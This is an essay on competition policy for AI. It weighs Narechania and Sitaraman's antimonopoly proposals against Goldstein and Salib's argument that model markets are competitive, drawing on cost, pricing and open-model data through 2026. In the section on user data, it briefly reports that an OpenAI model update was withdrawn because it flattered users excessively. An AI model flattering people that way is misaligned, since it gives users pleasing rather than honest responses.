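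These difficulties may explain why Narechania and Sitaraman describe rate regulation but don't recommend it for any particular layer of AI. They want cloud providers to charge uniform public prices, which is a weaker rule because each company still chooses its own price. If a government wanted to control prices, cloud computing would be a more practical place to start than models, because data centres and networks last longer and a commission could measure their costs more easily.

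### Whether the rules would help or harm innovation

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rules like these would increase innovation. They expect copying, overcharging and self-preferencing to discourage people from starting AI companies and investors from funding them. A rule that keeps the cloud neutral would give more developers a chance. They also say predictable rules would help companies in every layer plan.

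The main historical example in "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence" is the internet. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AT&T could sell computer services only through a separate company, and that other providers could use its lines on equal terms. Internet providers then reached homes over ordinary telephone lines without needing AT&T's permission, and many online businesses grew by using those connections. The rules probably helped, but so did cheap computers and the invention of the web. The size of the rules' effect is hard to judge because online businesses kept growing after the Commission freed broadband carriers from most of these duties in the early 2000s.

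Goldstein and Salib think regulation could do the opposite. A company invests in a new model because it hopes to charge more than the cost of running it, at least until others catch up. Patents similarly give inventors a temporary monopoly. Goldstein and Salib rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, for the idea that innovation is greatest when companies face some competition but not too much. They suggest that AI may already be near this point. About four companies lead and earn high profits as a reward, but others soon catch up and force them to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib think the best policy for now might be to do nothing.

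Goldstein and Salib cite a paper by Aghion and Howitt, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), in which the hope of monopoly profit drives research. The idea of a middle point comes more clearly from *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), which the two wrote with Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and Rachel Griffith. They compared British industries and found that companies patented most at moderate levels of competition. They argued that competition pushes companies to innovate when they are level with each other, because a small lead lets them escape it, but discourages companies that are far behind, because catching up brings them little profit.

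This theory doesn't clearly favour leaving AI alone. More competition should produce more innovation if the leading developers are nearly level, but it could produce less if most companies are far behind. Goldstein and Salib don't measure where AI lies on the curve, and evidence from British industries in the late twentieth century can't establish it. Their conclusion that the present number of companies may be about right is therefore a plausible guess.

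Goldstein and Salib's argument is much stronger against price control. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on a new training method that has a one-in-five chance of working. It needs to earn at least $5 billion from a success to break even on average. If a commission let it recover only the $1 billion plus a 10 per cent return, a success would earn $1.1 billion, and no sensible investor would fund the attempt. The commission could let the company charge customers for its failures too, but it would then have to decide which experiments customers should pay for. Goldstein and Salib argue that even the best experts disagree about where AI research is going.

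Separation and access rules don't require anyone to make that decision. Goldstein and Salib define NPU regulation as a system in which the government allows one company to dominate and controls its price and quality. That definition leaves out much of what Narechania and Sitaraman recommend. For example, a rule that keeps cloud companies out of the model business only makes sense if other companies can make models. Goldstein and Salib accept that tools meant to increase competition fit their analysis. Their essay also covers only the market for general-purpose models and sets vertical integration aside, so it doesn't directly address the cloud, where Narechania and Sitaraman most want separation.

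The objection does apply to one of Narechania and Sitaraman's earlier ideas. Their October 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that limiting who may enter the market could prevent wasteful investment in models. It gave the example of railways that built too many competing lines and went bankrupt. Goldstein and Salib would reply that several companies have to try different methods, even though most will fail, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Narechania and Sitaraman left entry restrictions out of their 2024 article, which makes their position easier to defend.

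Access rules can still discourage investment, particularly when they also regulate prices. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies rent parts of their networks to competitors at prices based on cost. The companies complained that they would bear the whole loss if a new line failed but have to share the gains if it succeeded. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission exempted most new fibre lines to homes to encourage companies to build them. A developer that had to share the benefits of its data through federated learning could make the same complaint, as could a cloud company that had to sell scarce chips to its competitors at cost.

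A duty to charge similar customers the same price is less of a threat, because the company can still set that price high enough to reward its investment. Goldstein and Salib's own reasoning partly supports such a duty. They want many companies to make large bets on different methods, which require chips and computing time. If a few cloud companies can refuse to supply these resources, or supply their partners first, fewer companies will be able to make such bets.

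## Industrial policy, public options and cooperatives

With the remaining tools in Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 article, a government would pay for new suppliers, become a supplier itself, or help customers own one, rather than restrict what AI companies may do.

### Subsidies and government purchasing

Industrial policy means public support for a chosen industry through grants, loan guarantees or tax breaks. Narechania and Sitaraman discuss it mainly in relation to chips, which are scarce and come from very few factories. Their example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. The Commerce Department hoped to attract enough private investment for at least two large clusters of chip factories in the United States.

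Narechania and Sitaraman worry about who receives the subsidies, because money for a dominant company may simply extend its lead, while money for a smaller one could create a competitor. They point out in a footnote that the department did not commit to having two independent firms run the two clusters. If one company ran both, the country would be safer from a disaster at a single site, but customers would still face one seller. They therefore want officials to consider competition when awarding grants. In 2024, they thought it was too early to tell whether the policy would increase competition or entrench the leaders.

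The four largest awards, worth about $25 billion, went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. All four are large, established companies, but an advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion and very few companies know how to run one. TSMC's $6.6 billion moves some production out of Taiwan but probably leaves chip designers just as dependent on TSMC. Intel and Samsung are well behind TSMC in making advanced chips for other companies, so funding them could increase competition by weakening TSMC's position.

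In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel was a reasonable choice by Narechania and Sitaraman's test, since it is the only American company with much chance of competing with TSMC. But the government now profits when Intel does well, and it controls tariffs, export licences and military contracts that affect Intel's competitors.

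One term of the deal discourages structural separation. Intel designs its own chips and also wants to manufacture chips for its competitors, which may hesitate to rely on it. Splitting the two businesses would remove that conflict. But if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. If the shares are worth more than that, a split could cost Intel's other shareholders money.

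A government can also influence the market as a customer. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a draft White House memorandum of November 2023 that told federal agencies to buy AI in ways that promote competition and do not "improperly entrench incumbents". The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's purchasing rules in April 2025 but kept protections against lock-in. Such rules are hard to apply to very cheap offers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. An agency saves money by accepting, but its staff may come to depend on one company's product, and few smaller developers could afford to match the price.

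### What a public option could do

Narechania and Sitaraman's main proposal for a public option is a government cloud, which could complement or replace separation and equal-treatment rules. Researchers and developers could rent computing power at a set price without relying on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The government could also release more public data so that start-ups could train models without a large company's data.

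In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman also argues that a public cloud would make government agencies less dependent on contracts with a few companies. He compares this dependence with defence contracting, where a lack of competition can lead to higher prices, worse service and delays.

In their joint article, Narechania and Sitaraman predict that public and private services will discipline each other. Customers could leave a private company that raised its prices, and competition would push the public service to improve. As evidence of such improvement, they cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's rubbish collection became more productive after private collectors began to compete with it. In their closing summary, they write that public options set a "price floor", but the mechanism they describe works as a ceiling, because it limits how much a private company can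 charge.

How well the ceiling works depends on the size of the public service. Suppose customers need 100 million hours of computing a year, which private companies sell for $3 an hour and which costs them $2 an hour to provide. A public cloud opens with room for 5 million hours a year and charges $2 an hour. Its customers save $5 million a year. The private companies lose 5 per cent of their sales, but they can keep charging everyone else $3 because the public cloud is full. To lower the price for everyone, the government would need enough spare capacity, or the ability to add it quickly, to serve any customer who wanted to switch.

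A small public cloud could still guarantee access for the people it served. It could also show a regulator what an hour of computing costs, which companies have an incentive to overstate. Narechania and Sitaraman expect the effect on competition to be marginal.

### The National AI Research Resource and CalCompute

The nearest thing to a national public option is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. After two and a half years, it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and other AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national website and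 help researchers find and use NAIRR resources. GrantExec's summary of the terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, indicates that the award does not pay for new computers.

Narechania and Sitaraman urged the government to make the NAIRR a "true public option" instead of paying for researchers to use the large companies' clouds. The NAIRR now combines resources from federal agencies and universities with contributions from more than 25 private-sector partners, by NSF's count. The companies involved include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). Their contributions save public money, but researchers who learn on a company's products may later find it hard to switch. Because the NAIRR serves research and education, it does little about the prices that start-ups pay.

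The same effort includes public data. The NSF is spending $24.5 million over five years on a National Data Platform, which Bruch (2026) describes as a way for researchers to find and analyse data wherever it is stored. The platform could help university scientists considerably, but scientific data is a poor substitute for the customer records that give a large company its data-network effect.

Access through the NAIRR is also insecure. Congress has not established the NAIRR in law, and in 2026 four senators reintroduced a bill to do so, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The task force that designed the NAIRR estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot in fiscal year 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

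The White House then proposed cutting the NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion for 2027, while asking for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, notes that Congress had rejected nearly identical cuts a year earlier. Under the proposal, government support for AI in science may grow even as the NSF, which runs the NAIRR, shrinks.

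California's CalCompute is closer to the design Narechania and Sitaraman want, because the state's law calls for a fully owned cloud platform, within the University of California if possible. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, describes it as a public option for start-ups as well as researchers and expects it to make a market dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft less concentrated.

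CalCompute is still a plan. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* calls for a consortium to draw up a framework, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of official reports has an entry for this, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, and an August 2026 copy shows no filing. The project also cannot start until lawmakers fund it, which they have not yet done.

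Other states have moved faster. New York set up Empire AI, a $400 million project run by a consortium of universities, according to CalMatters (2025). The University of Utah's Redtail supercomputer went online in 2026 at an estimated cost of $50 million, including $15 million from the legislature. It ranked 159th in the world for performance, according to Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah's 'AI supercomputer' debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026). The university intends it for businesses as well as researchers and state bodies, but the first call for AI projects was open only to people in the state's higher education system.

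These sums are far smaller than private spending. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year ending that June, or roughly $9 million an hour. The table shows how long each programme's budget would last at that rate.

| Programme | Money | Intended recipients or users | Microsoft's spending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion | Chipmakers and researchers | 8 months |
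| Government stake in Intel | $8.9 billion, partly from the CHIPS Act | Intel | 6 weeks |
| Empire AI | $400 million | New York researchers | 2 days |
| Redtail | $50 million | Utah researchers, state bodies and businesses | 5½ hours |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Researchers and educators nationwide | 4 hours |
| CalCompute | None yet | Researchers and start-ups | None |

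The NAIRR's figure leaves out the computing its partners supply, so it understates what researchers receive. Even so, none of the public computing projects is large enough to make a big cloud company lower its prices.

### AI owned by its users

A cooperative is a business owned and controlled by its customers, workers or suppliers. American examples include the outdoor retailer REI, Ace Hardware and the dairy company Land O'Lakes. Narechania and Sitaraman are interested in cooperatives because a monopoly owned by its customers has little reason to overcharge them.

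"An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence" draws on research by Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler on the early nineteenth century, when state legislatures gave companies monopolies over turnpikes, canals, railways and banks. Legislatures restricted shareholders' voting rights so that the people who used these services had more power in the companies. A merchant who owned a few shares in a turnpike, for example, would gain more from low tolls than from high dividends. As companies grew to national scale later in the century, antitrust law, federal regulation and modern cooperatives took over the task of controlling monopolies.

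Suppose the members of a computing cooperative buy 1 million hours at $3 each, and each hour costs $2 to provide. The cooperative returns the remaining $1 million to members in proportion to what they bought. A laboratory that bought a tenth of the hours gets $100,000 back, so it ends up paying $2 an hour, and no commission has to calculate that price. Hansmann therefore sees cooperatives as a way to avoid the costs of both monopoly and rate regulation.

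For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own and run together. Members would share computing and models without fearing that a large company would copy their ideas or raise its prices. They also imagine users governing a foundation model, or earning a stake in one by contributing data.

Paying people fairly for data would be hard. If a million people contribute to a model, removing any one person's records would hardly change it, so each contribution looks worthless even though the model depends on them collectively. Paying by volume would encourage people to submit junk. The article doesn't propose a way to value contributions.

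A research cloud is more practical, and a new federal programme resembles one. NSF is offering $100 million to support up to ten state or regional consortia in which universities, governments, companies and philanthropists pool resources. The federal money goes mainly to coordination and training, and the partners are to supply much of the rest. Whether a consortium works like a cooperative will depend on who controls it. If a company that donates chips can decide who uses them, the researchers are more like customers than owners.

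Members may also have different needs. A physics department might need 1,000 chips for a month, while a small college needs ten every afternoon for teaching. One vote per member would favour the many small colleges, while votes based on usage would favour the physics department.

### Whether public money can make a difference

Goldstein and Salib doubt that public funding for AI developers would achieve much. Private companies are already competing for a limited supply of chips and engineers, and Meta reportedly offered some engineers pay packages worth $100 million. A state laboratory that could not match such offers would probably fail to produce the best model. Goldstein and Salib also expect public money mostly to crowd out private investment, leaving total investment little changed.

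The objection about pay applies strongly to a government that wants to lead the industry, but much less to one that wants to give people access. A public service can offer open-weight models that someone else has trained, so it needs staff who can run computers and help users. The University of California San Diego already runs a chatbot called TritonGPT and has helped other campuses develop their own, according to CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to build a network based on open-weight models, and they say it would cost a fraction of what commercial products cost. An adviser to the colleges concedes that such systems are less intuitive and need more careful prompts.

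Scarce and expensive chips are a problem even for a service that only offers access. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, NSF official Ellen Zegura says the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She wants researchers to have the next level down, but warns they must stay within "shooting distance" of the top to be able to develop their ideas. If leading developers keep using more computing, a public service with a fixed budget will fall further behind.

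Whether the service crowds out private companies depends on who uses it. Companies don't lose a customer when it serves a professor who can't afford commercial computing. During a shortage, though, every chip the government buys is unavailable to a company. Goldstein and Salib would then be right that the total doesn't rise, but the chips would go to different people. That may be worthwhile because, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, large cloud companies often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI developers, while smaller laboratories struggle to get computing.

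The objection is more serious for a public cloud that is meant to lower prices. Such a cloud would have to be large to affect private companies' prices, and a large public cloud selling at cost would make investors less willing to build private ones. The harm would depend on how much of the private companies' profit came from weak competition and how much was a reasonable reward for risk. A government could avoid the problem by renting private computing for researchers, but that would add to the large cloud companies' sales, which Narechania and Sitaraman did not want.

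Goldstein and Salib would support a state project with a specific goal that the market was unlikely to pursue. Fully open models for science may qualify. NSF has committed $75 million to an Allen Institute for AI project to develop such models for fields including biology and materials science. Nvidia is contributing $77 million, so this public project depends on the dominant chip designer for about half its funding.

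Goldstein and Salib argue that leading AI companies are spending all their profits on research, along with hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. If a cooperative of users owned such a company, it would have no profits to share unless it cut that research, and cutting it would probably harm society. This is a good reason not to expect early dividends from a user-owned model developer, but it doesn't apply to a research cloud, whose members would benefit from cheaper computing and reliable access even if it never made a profit.

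Users might also want control over a model regardless of its profits, for example to decide how it handles their data. Goldstein and Salib favour more public control over AI companies and broad sharing of the gains, but don't see why cooperatives would achieve either better than regulation and taxation. Cooperatives also have trouble raising money, because outside investors cannot expect the usual share of profits and control. American farmers faced this difficulty in the 1930s when they formed cooperatives to electrify areas that private utilities had not served, and they built their networks largely with cheap federal loans.

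## 2025–2026: the dispute over whether AI models are a natural monopoly

Developers who can download a good open-weight model for free depend less on the owner of a slightly better one. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman doubted that free models would do much to limit the power of the largest AI companies. Open-weight models have since come within months of matching the leading models, and critics cite them as evidence that AI models are not a natural monopoly.

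### Doubts about open-source models

Researchers at Stanford and several organisations that publish or host open-source models had argued that these models would promote competition. Narechania and Sitaraman replied that openness is a matter of degree. A company can publish a model's parameters but keep its training data secret, or restrict what others do with the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which they cite, requires any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so the companies best placed to challenge Meta can't freely use its model.

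An open model also needs chips and usually a cloud to run on, and a few companies control both. Narechania and Sitaraman expect those companies to favour their own models or build them into products that people already use. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, using the work of open-source developers to compete with them.

Openness can even help a dominant company. Google gives away the Android operating system, which attracts app developers and helps it compete with Apple, but phone buyers still have only two real choices. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, and can easily adopt what outside researchers make with it.

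Narechania and Sitaraman point out that Linux, an open-source operating system, has never seriously challenged Windows, and it runs on only about 4 per cent of desktop computers. But Linux runs most cloud servers, where the buyers are companies whose engineers can install and adapt it. An application developer choosing an AI model is more like those companies than like someone choosing a laptop.

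### DeepSeek and Sitaraman's response

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that was only slightly behind OpenAI's best. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost just over $5 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, an older and much weaker model. *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly*, published by ICLE, a think tank sceptical of antitrust intervention, concluded that dominance in AI was more fragile than markets and regulators had believed.

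The $5 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training run. It leaves out the research and earlier experiments through which DeepSeek learned to train the model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib, who rely on the figure, admit this in a footnote, but reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. The comparison with OpenAI is fair if both figures leave out the same things. But the ability to copy V3 isn't worth much now that better models are free, and a company that wants to compete has to pay for research on the next model.

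They also cite a report that DeepSeek trained its "hit AI model" for just $294,000. DeepSeek made that model, R1, by training V3 further, so the figure excludes the cost of V3.

Writing alone in 2025, Sitaraman feared that DeepSeek's success and Vice President J.D. Vance's recent Paris speech attacking "excessive regulation" would together persuade policymakers to leave American AI companies alone so that they could keep up with China. He argued that competition drives innovation in the long run, and that parts of the AI stack had very little competition.

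Sitaraman described the model layer as "more competitive", although he called even its newer companies "well-resourced juggernauts". His examples of monopoly and oligopoly came from chips and cloud computing, and he did not mention natural monopoly. DeepSeek's success does little to weaken an argument based on those examples, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips. It does weaken the case for regulating models, and Sitaraman did not say whether model owners should still face the same duties as cloud companies.

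### Training costs compared with demand

In a 2026 essay, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue against Narechania's theory that high training costs and user data push AI towards monopoly. They think market power is the wrong problem to focus on, though they want governments to regulate AI for other reasons, such as the risk that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons.

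Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training is low relative to the demand for AI. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion. But ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and Goldstein and Salib estimate that serving them costs about $5 billion. They expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025.

One firm with those costs would spend $6 billion. If a second firm took half the customers, it would have to train its own model, and the two would spend $7 billion. Costs are still subadditive, so the market meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly, the one Goldstein and Salib use. But the second firm adds only about 17 per cent to total spending, and customers might think a choice is worth that. Goldstein and Salib concede that a second firm's investment is partly wasted. Their title therefore overstates their argument, which supports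 only the conclusion that the tendency to natural monopoly may be too weak to matter much.

Even that conclusion depends on what counts as the cost of making a model. The news report they cite for the $5 billion said that OpenAI might spend $7 billion on training and running models in 2024. If $5 billion of that was for running them, the other $2 billion was for training. Each firm must also pay for research and failed experiments, which could cost more than the final training run. The table keeps the running cost at $5 billion and varies how much each firm must spend before it can serve anyone.

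| Training and research per firm | One firm | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion (17% more) | $9 billion (50% more) |
| $2 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion (29% more) | $13 billion (86% more) |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion (50% more) | $25 billion (150% more) |

Goldstein and Salib count about four leading developers, so the last column is closest to the real market. It overstates the waste somewhat, because companies that try different methods learn things that a single company would miss.

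The same assumption affects how hard it is to enter the market. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI has $8 billion left after paying to serve its customers. A firm an eighth of its size would have $1 billion left, enough to train a model. If a firm instead had to spend $5 billion on training and research, it would need to be more than 60 per cent of OpenAI's size.

Goldstein and Salib also point out that once a market outgrows a factory, a second firm may be able to build another more cheaply than the first firm can. This doesn't apply well to models. A company may need more chips to serve more customers, but it can copy a trained model to a new data centre for almost nothing and doesn't need to train it again.

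### How cheap it is to catch up

Goldstein and Salib argue that a competitor can cheaply make a model that is nearly as good as the best one and can take customers from it. They call this fast following, and it is possible partly because training methods improve. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million to match two years later. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, they write, a competitor could have waited a few years, built the same line for much less and competed on price.

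Following the leader is also cheap because extra computing brings diminishing returns. In a 2020 study that Goldstein and Salib cite, using ten times as much computing reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 11 per cent. A company that spent a tenth as much on computing as the leader would therefore have an only slightly worse model by that measure.

A small difference in error rates can still matter to customers. Suppose a programming task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about 37 per cent of such tasks, while one that is right 98 per cent of the time will complete about 13 per cent. Programmers might pay much more for the better model.

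A more serious difficulty is that the leader keeps improving its models. The $12.5 million buys a model that matches the best from two years earlier. Goldstein and Salib also cite an Epoch estimate that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. If both trends hold, a leader that spent $100 million at the start will spend $800 million two years later. The table shows what a follower would have to spend at that point.

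| Distance behind the leader | Follower's training cost |
|---|---|
| None | $800 million |
| 4 months | $400 million |
| 8 months | $200 million |
| 1 year | $100 million |
| 2 years | $12.5 million |

For example, the best model from eight months earlier cost $400 million to train, and better methods have since halved the cost of matching it. A follower that stays two years behind spends very little. One that stays four months behind spends half as much as the leader, and its costs also double every eight months. Only close followers, which bear these higher costs, put much pressure on the price of the best models.

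Goldstein and Salib say that matching the best model six months later is cheap. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which came out about seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o. They give no training cost for GPT-4o, however, and instead compare V3's cost with GPT-4's. They say V3 appeared "just a year" after GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3.

A more recent comparison supports them better. Epoch AI gives almost the same capability score to GPT-5, from August 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing for training as OpenAI, whereas the trend of computing needs halving every eight months would predict nearly half. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. By its figures, DeepSeek also used more than twice as much computing for V4-Pro as for the version of R1 released eleven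 months earlier, which suggests that following the leading developers is becoming more expensive.

A follower can also save money by training its model on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. The leader then pays for part of the follower's progress. If followers rely heavily on distillation, leaders could slow them down and raise their costs by restricting access to the leading models.

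### User data and differences between products

Narechania argued that the first company with customers learns from them before anyone else can. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer drives progress in AI. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more and more human-written text. The most important method now is reinforcement learning. A model tries many times to solve a hard problem whose answer is easy to check, such as one in mathematics. When it succeeds, training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely.

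For this, a developer needs good problems, virtual environments in which the model can work on them, and a reliable way to score the results. It doesn't need records of customers' conversations. Goldstein and Salib add that user data brings diminishing returns and can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much. They take this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on users' preferences.

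This is a good answer for general-purpose models, but Narechania's 2022 article was about applications such as song recommenders. A computer can't check whether a particular listener will enjoy a song the way it can check a proof, so the company that runs a recommender still has to learn this from its listeners. The 2022 argument may therefore hold for many applications even if it fails for the models underneath them.

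Reinforcement learning may also replace one advantage of size with another. Skilled engineers must design the virtual environments, which a company can reuse to train its next model. A competitor must build or buy its own. Fixed costs like this make a natural monopoly more likely, and Goldstein and Salib don't include this one in their figures.

They accept that data from real use could become important again. For instance, a model learning an electrician's work might watch by video and tell a person what to do. They doubt that the recordings would count as user data, because the developer might be paying the electrician rather than the other way round. Whether other companies could obtain similar recordings matters more for competition. A developer that already had thousands of electricians as customers would find such recordings easier to collect.

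Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that AI products differ. Some people find Claude's manner less annoying than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at writing code while another is better at mathematics. Customers may therefore pay for both indefinitely. The essay's only evidence for these differences is a blog post, but the general point is sound, and Narechania had made it himself about song recommenders.

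The argument that customers have strong preferences among models is in some tension with the argument about fast followers. If customers do have strong preferences, a free model that is nearly as good will take fewer of them away from Claude or ChatGPT and have less effect on prices. If customers don't care which model they use, free models will hold prices down, but a second firm's training costs are then closer to pure duplication.

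### The market in 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. On this index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months. In 2024, Narechania and Sitaraman warned that open models might "quickly fall behind", which hasn't happened so far.

The four-month figure may understate the gap. The gap corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

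Restrictive licences have also become less of a concern. Epoch classes several of the strongest open models of 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as unrestricted. But companies that give models away can stop doing so. According to Epoch's records, Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, through an API in April 2026, and the Chinese company Alibaba did the same with Qwen3.7-Max in May.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which may limit their effect on American customers, because a bank or government agency that won't use a Chinese model has fewer free alternatives. Only American models have led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months.

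No company stays at the top of the index for long. GPT-4 led for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

These figures probably exaggerate the rivalry somewhat. They count models, so a company overtaking its own earlier model may count as a change of leader. Some leads are also too small to mean much. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but Epoch's uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. Still, the figures would look quite different if one company were pulling steadily away from the others.

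Prices have also fallen. Goldstein and Salib cite an eightfold drop over about eight months, from $10 per million input tokens for OpenAI's o3 to $1.25 for GPT-5. They date o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released it in April, so the drop took only four months. OpenAI had already cut o3's price to $2 when it released GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 was only about 38 per cent cheaper at launch.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief of June 2026, gives a broader measure. It found that model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. That is fast, but much slower than in Goldstein and Salib's example. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight over three years.

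Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong, because even a monopolist usually cuts its prices when its costs fall. Epoch AI attributes the decline to efficiency gains as well as competition. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading developers are losing money, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. If so, investors are in effect helping to pay for customers' use of AI, and prices could rise when those investors want a return.

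A lower price per token may not lower a customer's bill. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price falls by 80 per cent but a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The agent may also do more useful work, so the higher bill isn't necessarily a sign of monopoly.

The OECD still calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" because entry is so expensive. It lists user data, economies of scale and AI systems that help improve themselves among the things that could give early leaders a lasting advantage. An advantage from self-improvement would not depend on customers, so Goldstein and Salib's reply to Narechania about user data doesn't address it. The OECD describes these as risks and does not claim that any company has secured such a lead.

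For some of these risks it cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose article *Concentrating Intelligence* appeared in 2025. They found fierce competition among developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk on whether foundation models meet the conditions for a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib count both works among the warnings that AI may become a natural monopoly. They object that these analyses, like Narechania and Sitaraman's, date from before reasoning models and DeepSeek changed the market. That is a reason to check the older conclusions against newer data, but the basic cost structure of expensive training and cheap copies hasn't changed.

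Supporters of regulation can also make their case without claiming that models are a natural monopoly. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) object that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which they call the dominant builders of foundation models, build and buy applications while selling models to competing developers. They would forbid the three companies from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality. Asad Ramzanali works at Sitaraman's Vanderbilt centre, and Tom Wheeler is the former Federal Communications Commission chairman whom Narechania and Sitaraman quoted in 2024.

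Their argument requires only that some developers depend on a few companies with competing products. Open models weaken that dependence if they are good enough for the developers' customers, but not if those customers insist on the best model. Determining which is true requires data on what customers buy, as well as evidence on capabilities and prices, and the OECD says market-share data are difficult to obtain.

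### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of staying ahead

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis because those markets are older and scholars have written more about them. In a footnote, they agree with Narechania and Sitaraman that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for AI models. They don't predict whether the concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to challenge Nvidia.

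The omission matters to their conclusion that customers will gain most from AI. In one of their scenarios, the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year for 20 years. By 2045 four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to about 1 per cent, or $100 billion each, so nearly all the benefit goes to the rest of society. Goldstein and Salib admit that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture that benefit instead. If the four companies all had to buy chips from one supplier, for example, competition among them might mainly enrich that supplier.

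Goldstein and Salib suppose that competition in the market for models will push prices down almost to the cost of running a model. But a company that charges only that much can't recover what it spent on training. In their own example of two ping-pong-ball factories, a second factory isn't worth building for the same reason.

They answer that a leading developer can charge more until others catch up. Whether this is profitable depends on how long the lead lasts and how much it cost to obtain. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a new model and earns $300 million a month from it, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If the lead lasts eight months, the developer earns $2.4 billion and makes a profit, but if it lasts only four, the developer earns $1.2 billion and loses $800 million. If the next model costs twice as much, an eight-month lead won't recover the cost unless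 demand also grows.

Fast followers could therefore lower prices for older models while leaving fewer companies willing to pay for the newest ones. So far this hasn't happened, because investors keep supplying money and demand keeps growing.

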